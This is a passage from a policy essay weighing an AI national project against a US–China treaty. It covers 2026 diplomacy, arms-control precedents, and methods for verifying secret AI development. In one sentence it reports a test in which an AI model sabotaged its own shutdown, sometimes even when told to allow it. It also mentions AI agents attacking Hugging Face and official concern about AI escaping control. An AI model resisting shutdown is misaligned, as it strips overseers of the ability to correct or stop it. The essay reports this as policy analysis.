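That can be enough to change the decision. Suppose a national project carries a 10% risk of losing control and a 15% risk of dictatorship at home, while not building one carries a 30% risk of dictatorship by a rival. Let losing control count as 100 units of harm and either dictatorship as 60. The expected harm is then 19 for the project and 18 for not building one, which slightly favors not building. If dictatorship at home counts as only 30, the project's expected harm falls to 14.5 and building looks better.

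Aschenbrenner would need a good reason to use the lower number. He writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, and that he supports democracy because it lets people experiment and correct their mistakes. An American dictator with a superintelligence could take away that freedom as thoroughly as a Chinese dictator could.

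## Would the United States and China agree to restraint?

People who want a treaty and people who want a national project make opposite predictions about how Washington and Beijing would behave if both believed superintelligence was near. MIRI's team expects self-interest to be enough, because two leaders who think everyone loses a race don't need to trust each other to want it stopped. The country that is behind has a further reason to sign, since an enforced tie is better for it than a race it would probably lose. But the rules would have to bind both sides. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026) that if one party stays outside the rules, the others have little reason to slow down alone (*米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, "If AI has a 20% chance of destroying humanity, what should we do?").

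Aschenbrenner expects the same belief to sharpen the rivalry, because a government that understands what superintelligence could do will want to have it first. Other sceptics think China would sign an agreement and then cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI arms control partly because American law would force American companies to obey a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. They say China is also behind in AI models and in the hardware that runs them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. Treaty supporters think being behind gives China a reason to sign, but Dodge and Hochberg think it is why the United States should refuse.

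They would rather cut off China's access to chips, chipmaking tools and cloud computing, and develop AI as quickly as possible. They mention a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. But their conclusion doesn't consider that the United States might lose control of the AI it was hurrying to build. The advice makes most sense to someone who thinks that risk is small.

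### What the two governments did in 2026

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, less than two weeks before Trump and Xi were to meet in Washington. Altman suggested the two presidents could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*. Neither government showed any interest. On 13 September Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation, but he worried about losing America's edge and said winning would help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That day Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering".

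The September meeting produced a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments planned the next session of their AI dialogue for November. They didn't quite agree on what to call the subject. The White House said both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

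The new term "super intelligence" makes American statements harder to interpret. On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use it for AI in general and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). When he speaks of cooperating on super intelligence, he may not mean systems smarter than people.

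Just after the summit, Trump openly rejected restraint, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He compared fears about AI to global warming and the investigation of his ties to Russia, and spoke of "all of these different hoaxes". He also rejected working with China on the technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

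The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. There, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But a day later Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" (quoted in jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders wanted people always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

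Neither commitment appears in the record published by Xinhua, China's state news agency. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump lists super intelligence alongside farm products and energy as an area for cooperation, which sounds more like trade than restraint. The record describes one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, but AI safety appears only as something Xi called for.

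None of this limits the development of AI. Neither government promised to train smaller models, slow down research or admit inspectors. A country could obey a rule about AI in military decisions while building superintelligence as fast as possible. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so this rule mostly extends an older one. Meanwhile the United States was still restricting China's AI development instead of its own. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship.

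Trump moved from refusing any brakes to talking about joint guardrails in eight weeks, which gives treaty supporters some encouragement. The safety channel also resembles part of the second stage of the path MIRI's team sketched, in which officials set up secure lines of communication. But the first stage includes tracking chips, and the two governments have announced no joint effort to do that.

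### The Chinese debate

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The article says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that people don't expect, and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

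青原 notes that negotiators often need years to agree on a technical standard, while AI changes from day to day. 青原 proposes building trust first through less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, and does not call for anyone to slow down. This is a sensible way to improve relations between rivals, but it would leave limits on frontier AI until last. If AGI is only a few years away, the negotiators may never reach them.

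An article in a party journal is also not policy, and some readers take this one as the journal's own view. But Chinese regulators have worried about loss of control for longer than the American debate of 2026 might suggest. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces the concern to an official safety framework of September 2024, which said a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. A 2025 version added that AI could make a sudden leap in intelligence. Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the latest version warns of a self-accelerating trend. In May 2026, regulators also told developers of AI agents to ensure they could detect, block and recover from improper behaviour.

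These documents are aimed largely at Chinese companies, so they are better evidence of real concern than speeches at summits. But Beijing's answer to the danger is to govern AI while developing it quickly. Xi said in July that AI should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (求是网, 2026) ("Let AI, this fine horse, run both fast and steadily"), a commentary on that speech on *Qiushi*'s website, describes stability without speed as stagnation. A few days later, the same site discussed the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026) ("Who should take the blame for AI that may get out of control?"). The article accepts that loss of control is a real risk, but blames the American preference for markets over safety and rules out refusing to develop AI.

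Officials can evidently accept that AI might threaten human survival and still want to develop it quickly, which is a problem for treaty supporters. But the prediction from MIRI's team is about leaders who expect to lose control, and neither Xi nor Trump has said anything like that. The two governments may not share timelines either, since CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology.

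Some Chinese officials seem to fear American AI more than uncontrolled AI. In a September article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also called for the "healthy and orderly" development of AI. In *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*, Hengesbaugh uses Chen's article to argue that Beijing has its own reasons to want stronger rules. But Beijing could equally well respond to the threat Chen describes by building comparable models.

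### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Chinese commentators mostly see the American companies' slowdown proposals as attempts to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes one analyst who accuses the leading companies of trying to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. It adds that Amodei, in his essay, also supported keeping advanced chips away from China. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and chose experts who fit the state's position. But some of its evidence is hard to dismiss, including Anthropic's commitment to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing services over ten years.

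Beijing's criticism also contradicts Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China wants AI arms control so that it can cheat. If it did, it should have welcomed a proposal to slow American companies down, but it accused the Americans of fear-mongering. China has proposed international bodies and shared technology, and in 2026 it founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Dodge and Hochberg have reasons to suspect that these efforts would spread American technology to China, but that is a different objection from saying China would break a limit on development.

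China's willingness to agree depends heavily on the kind of limit. Suppose a Chinese company is six months behind an American one at the normal pace. If both then work at half speed, the Chinese company needs a year to reach the point where the American company is now. A speed limit therefore lengthens the American lead, while a fixed ceiling removes it, because the Chinese company can catch up within six months after the American company stops there. Amodei proposed a speed limit and wanted to keep the chip controls. MIRI's draft agreement has a fixed ceiling, which ought to appeal much more to Beijing, so China's reaction to Amodei is weak evidence of how it would respond to a halt.

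The same difference has the opposite effect in Washington, which is a problem for treaty supporters. A president who is proud of "leading by a lot" will find a ceiling harder to accept than a speed limit. The United States could try to make a speed limit more attractive to China by lifting some of its chip controls, but this would give up part of the lead the limit was supposed to preserve.

Chinese laboratories have their own reasons to keep developing AI. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If that's right, they have little reason to fear extinction or to expect a decisive advantage over the United States. Either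 that fear or that expectation could spread quickly if the self-improving models worked.

### What earlier treaties asked of the leader

Both camps appeal to the history of arms control. The table lists the main agreements and how many years each took from the first draft or formal talks to signature.

| Agreement | Negotiated | What the side that was ahead gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965–1968 | Almost nothing, because the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons |
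| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969–1972 | A whole class of weapons, which the United States had already renounced |
| SALT I, on strategic missiles and missile defence | 1969–1972 | Little on offensive missiles, because it left out multiple warheads |
| INF Treaty, on intermediate-range missiles | 1981–1987 | The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846 |
| START I, on strategic nuclear weapons | 1982–1991 | Neither side had a clear overall lead |

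SALT I is the least encouraging of these for a treaty on AI. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The agreement didn't restrict putting several independently aimed warheads on one missile, which the United States had recently begun doing and the Soviet Union couldn't yet do. Both sides then added thousands of warheads. A similar AI agreement might limit chips but leave out the algorithms in which American companies lead.

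The accompanying treaty on missile defence lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences the treaty banned. Chinese officials could cite this when Americans ask whether China would keep its word.

The INF Treaty is a better precedent. The Soviet Union had more of the missiles in question and agreed to destroy all of them under American inspection. It could give them up because it kept thousands of other nuclear weapons and its security didn't depend on these missiles. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would be giving up much more by agreeing to restraint.

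The history of the Biological Weapons Convention gives both camps evidence for their views. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before there was a treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons for deterrence, and cheap biological weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries. So a leading country can give up a dangerous technology when it sees little to gain from keeping it, which is roughly how MIRI hopes governments will come to see superintelligence. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. The convention had no inspections, and the other members survived the cheating because the weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage.

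This supports the claim about signing and cheating better than the examples Dodge and Hochberg choose. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the victors had imposed that treaty on Germany and, by Dodge and Hochberg's own account, knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. They also cite Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. One of the clearest was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet government did not admit the violation and agree to dismantle the radar until 1989. That delay was tolerable for a radar but would be far too long for a secret project close to superintelligence.

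The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the weakest evidence that rivals will accept an equal limit, because it let the leaders stay ahead. China denounced the treaty as an attempt by the superpowers to keep their monopoly, much as *Global Times* now describes American calls for a slowdown, and joined only in 1992, 28 years after its first nuclear test. If China treats AI similarly, it will be more willing to accept limits once it has caught up. SALT I also suggests that rivals of the United States are more willing to accept limits once they have caught up, which counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to get far ahead and then offer a deal.

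### Could they agree in time?

If the talks that began in September 2026 took as long as SALT I, the two governments would have an agreement in about March 2029. At the pace of START I, they would finish in 2035. Both dates are later than 2027, when Kokotajlo's group expects a "superhuman AI researcher". Forlini quotes Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, who judged before the September summit that any kind of agreement was "a long way" off. The two governments still hadn't settled basic questions, such as which models to test and how.

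A treaty can also take years to enter into force after it is signed. START I took more than three, partly because the Soviet Union broke up in the meantime. The United States and Russia agreed its successor, New START, in about a year, but by then their inspectors had 15 years of practice, whereas AI inspectors have none.

Governments have reached agreements faster after a scare. In August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The final round of talks took less than two weeks, but the three countries had been discussing a test ban since 1958. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. This suggests that governments should work out the technical details of an AI agreement before a crisis, because they are unlikely to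 have time afterwards.

The United States and China could also begin without a treaty. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Kokotajlo suggests much the same approach for AI, with the United States regulating its own companies first and inviting China to match it. A president could probably get a few American companies to stop their largest training runs within days, while a treaty would take years.

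But Gorbachev led a country that was falling apart and wanted better relations with the West, whereas Xi leads one that is catching up. Bush and Gorbachev also set up no inspections for these promises, but each country kept more than enough nuclear weapons to deter the other even if the other cheated. A matched pause in AI would offer no such protection. If either government suspected that the other was still training in secret, it would have a strong reason to resume its own training.

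## Could secret development be detected in time?

A government that stops its own AI development needs to know whether its rival has stopped too, and to find out early enough to respond if the rival hasn't. Inspectors would have to check where the AI chips are, what their owners use them for, and what AI researchers are working on.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined the first two problems for MIRI. They assumed the cheater was a government willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They think countries could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to start very soon, although they say most of the methods need years of research first. Countries could start before that research is finished because physical access can often replace the missing technology. An inspector who can enter a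 data centre and leave cameras there needs less sophisticated hardware than one who has to check it from another country.

### Where the chips are

The simplest method resembles a nuclear inspection. Countries declare every data centre that holds AI chips, and inspectors visit to check a random sample against a register. Cameras and perimeter controls show whether anyone moves chips out between visits. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be working within a year. The hard part is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings.

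New chips are much easier to track than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new one from the factory. But nobody has kept a central record of the millions already in use.

Searching for secret data centres is less reliable, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and AI chips are hard to tell from other computers at a distance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. In a later draft agreement, MIRI expects intelligence agencies to find a site with only 10,000.

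Chips could also report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a message and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. But if someone extracted the chip's secret signing key, another machine could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a capable government. They think secure new chips are at least two years away, and that factories would then need more than a year to replace most of the chips in use. Putting existing chips in tamper-proof cases with a small secure processor would be quicker. The cases might take one to two years to develop and another year to make and fit.

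### What the chips are doing

A data centre's operator could log every job its chips ran, and inspectors could repeat some of the jobs to check that the log was accurate. The operator would then have to show that the chips' unexplained hours were too few for a banned training run.

Secret training runs are hard to detect when the compute limit is low. A run at the level banned by MIRI's draft takes about 280,000 H100-hours, while a site with 10,000 H100s has nearly 88 million in a year. To rule out a banned run, inspectors would have to account for 99.7% of those hours. They would also need to repeat the jobs somewhere that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

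A cruder option is to limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart find this especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. But the limit wouldn't stop a model running inside one of these groups from doing AI research.

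*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check all data entering or leaving a data centre by cable. Devices on every cable would compute a short fingerprint of the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility examine it. The operator couldn't substitute other data, because its fingerprint wouldn't match. The aim is to make it practically impossible to send the results of an undeclared job out over the cables. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the results out on a disk.

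*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need simple, single-purpose checking hardware in the data centres and a shared facility for confidential computations. According to the report, some other AI activities would probably be harder to check.

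### What researchers are doing

Limiting chips would not stop people from finding better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic advances used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

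Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban. Governments could start using several of them almost immediately, including whistleblower schemes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees at each company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

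Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher would have AI systems screen the companies' code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the systems received all the code and that nobody had tricked them.

Another check would be to inspect training runs at large, monitored data centres for unfamiliar methods. If a secret group invented a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, it couldn't use the algorithm at these sites without revealing it, though it could still use it on the hidden chips.

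Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier AI research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Probably tens of thousands of researchers would be worth monitoring. Both estimates matter much less once AI systems can do the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but very few staff, so fewer people might inform on it. For this reason, Scher considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem and remains unsure how easily countries could verify a ban.

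Plan A would rely on research transparency instead of a general research ban, which could expose violations at declared laboratories but would reveal nothing about undeclared ones. Planned Obsolescence explains that outsiders could even run a company's experiments. Rival companies' researchers could object as soon as they saw something that broke the spirit of a rule, so regulators wouldn't have to foresee every loophole.

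### How much could a secret project do?

Plan A gives the most detailed published estimate of what inspectors might miss. According to Astral Codex Ten, it expects them to locate 98.5% of existing chips, mostly through the size of the largest data centres and chipmakers' sales records. Owners would move these chips to licensed sites open to the other country's auditors. Plan A estimates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

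In the story, China's secret project is fairly small, with the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The authors' 80% range for what China could divert, if it began a year before the deal, is 0.1% to 1.4%, or 200,000 to 2.8 million chips.

A rough calculation shows where an estimate of a decade could come from. About half of the 200 million chips do AI research. Suppose research using all 100 million of those chips would reach superintelligence in one year. The table gives the time a secret project would need under two rules for how much a shortage of chips slows research. Under the first, the pace of research is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. The second uses the AI Futures Project's estimate, reported in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that ten times as many chips make an intelligence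 explosion about five times faster.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Square-root rule | Fivefold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 41 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 19 years |
| 3 million (1.5% of the total) | 6 years | 12 years |

A decade looks reasonable, even cautious, for the project in the story, but less safe if China hides everything that inspectors might miss. All of these figures also depend on the secret project getting no better algorithms.

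The AI Futures Project gives the story's secret project a less than 10% chance of staying hidden and moving fast enough, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. One reader objected that slowing America down would be a victory for China even if the secret project failed, but China would get that by signing the treaty and complying. The secret project adds only a small chance of winning and a much larger chance of getting caught, so whether it is worth trying depends on the punishment. If exposure merely restarts the race, a government that expects superintelligence to decide everything might well accept a one-in-ten chance of success.

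### What if someone finds a more efficient algorithm?

Counting chips can reveal secret development only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them. One critic of Plan A argues that if researchers keep publishing freely, somebody will probably discover how to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Every hidden project would then have the method, and inspectors could not find all the computers capable of running it.

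Smaller improvements would also add up. If the historical trend that MIRI cites continued for five years, a secret project that got all the new methods could do with 500,000 hidden chips what would have taken more than 120 million at the start.

The plan is meant to address this problem by making progress come mainly from additional chips, which a secret project can't copy. Regulators would slow work on algorithms and steer companies towards improvements that are hard to steal or useless on a small scale, such as huge libraries of training tasks or software designed for one kind of chip. Some of the most important past advances appear to have helped much more in large training runs than in small ones, which gives this approach some support.

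The reply works better against gradual improvements than against a completely new approach. It also relies on regulators rejecting dangerous methods that everyone can read about. Forethought points out that a country leaving the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. MIRI's research ban addresses the problem more directly, but it would be hard to enforce against a few people with eight chips. If a very efficient algorithm got out, neither plan's inspectors could do much about it.

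### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, economist Gan (2026) examines how long a country would have to respond to a secret project, and how a pause would change that time. In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months, and the follower considers cheating.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by copying what the leader has already done. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps less as the gap shrinks, and the follower closes the last part mostly through its own, much slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close a six-month gap after the leader stops.

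Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore work faster. It needs 8.6 months to catch up if it starts one year into the pause, but only 5.7 if it starts after two years, even though the leader's visible advantage hasn't changed.

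The leader deters cheating by monitoring the follower and threatening to resume its own development. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1 and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, no more than complying. Inspectors can therefore deter a breakout even if one that went ahead would succeed about two times in three.

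As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to find a secret project, so keeping the chance of finding it at 32% takes more intensive and expensive monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. In the example, the cost reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

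Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates:

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
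| The follower has as much compute as the leader and does no copying | Never |

The 31.8 months in the second row falls so close to the end of the pause that a cheater couldn't catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so it isn't really a breaking point.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race that nobody wanted. The mechanism is more believable than the dates because it depends only on a cheater's research capacity continuing to grow while the frontier does not advance.

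The time to respond depends on how well inspectors can track new chips. Gan assumes that the follower's secret programme grows in step with national compute. If new chips instead went straight from the factory to monitored sites, a secret project would have to rely mostly on chips it had hidden at the start, and that time would shrink much more slowly, though better algorithms could still shorten it.

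A follower that catches up with a frozen frontier may still lose the race. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for all 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but the leader restarts with far more research capacity and is still first to reach the model's final level, AI better than top human experts. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its lead while it lasts, for example to attack.

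### When does the breakout argument hold?

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between close rivals would collapse because a small head start could become a decisive advantage. In Gan's framework, if a successful breakout is worth 10 instead of 3.2, with the other values unchanged, inspectors need an 83% chance of catching a cheater in time instead of 32%. Neither country would pay for that even on the first day, unless monitoring cost about 63% less than Gan assumes. So if governments value superintelligence as highly as Aschenbrenner expects, he is probably right about any treaty that relies on expensive inspections and the threat of a renewed race.

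That threat is also less credible when a race is more dangerous. When Gan uses the AI Futures Project's much higher estimates of danger, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than resume racing, so its threat isn't credible for the first six months. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly and the threat more credible, but cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that fear a race this much need another way to punish cheating, such as the attacks that MIRI's draft and Plan A both provide for.

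A treaty could weaken the breakout argument most directly by limiting the growth of computing power. MIRI's draft restricts research on better chips and bans large training runs, so a country would have little legal use for a much bigger stock of chips, though in an open breakout it could still use any it had. Under Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 and then by roughly 25–100% a year, which is much slower than the fourfold annual growth in Gan's main example. If compute doubled every 18 months instead of every six, a rough scaling would stretch Gan's result from 18.9 months to nearly five years, about as long as Plan A's pause in the late 2030s.

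But the number of chips already built matters too. Forethought calculates that compute under Plan A would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Under the fivefold rule, an intelligence explosion that would take a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so even an inspector who noticed within a week might be too late. Davidson, who makes this argument, accepts that the extra chips could also make AI safer, and is much less worried about them if the ordinary race would almost certainly have been fatal.

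Davidson's greatest doubt is whether anyone would carry out the threat to destroy data centres. If the United States cheated, China would have to destroy American data centres and expect to lose its own in return. To stop the Americans from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy their chip factories and robot industries, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A leader who hesitated for a few days could lose everything, so Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might order the strikes without human approval. That would prevent hesitation but make a false alarm far more dangerous.

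Davidson would rather start by stopping growth in the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become the basis of the economy. Plan A gives good reasons for the opposite choice, but Davidson seems to have the better argument on the narrower question of breakout.

A faster response would also help. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as a violation and keep their own research teams ready to restart. Shared safety research would help by making cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. In Gan's example, it adds about six and a half months, if inspectors can check the research without adding much to the cost of monitoring.

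None of these terms removes the problem of nearly equal rivals. If a follower still six months behind had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The history of arms control suggests that China will be more willing to accept limits once it has caught up, but in Gan's model an agreement would also be hardest to keep then.

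### Could inspectors be ready before AGI?

Kokotajlo's group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. Plan A estimates that equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to prepare, so it would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028 if engineers had everything they needed in December 2026. Tamper-proof cases for existing chips would take until late 2028 or 2029, and secure new chips would take longer.

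Engineers don't have everything they need. The hardware company Amodo describes its pilot system in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system combines network taps with repeated computations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. *Fides*, an open-source prototype of one of these taps, cites an Amodo status report that listed 17 strands of engineering work the approach requires, only four of which were active. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes the field as in its infancy and short of talent, money and coordination.

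These projects also focus on data centres that inspectors already know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on adding monitoring to existing sites, does not cover undeclared data centres, though its author calls them a very important problem that politics may do more to solve than technology. If Scher is right that undeclared sites are the hardest part of verification, successful pilots would still leave the main route for cheating open.

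Governments could start with cruder methods that don't need new hardware, such as registering chips, putting inspectors and cameras in data centres, and paying whistleblowers. These would work best for a nearly complete shutdown, since it is much easier to confirm that a data centre is switched off than to work out what it is computing. Each use of AI that a treaty allows adds something for inspectors to check, and the methods for some of those checks don't exist yet. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the only agreement that governments could verify in time might be one that switches off far more than either MIRI's draft or Plan A would.
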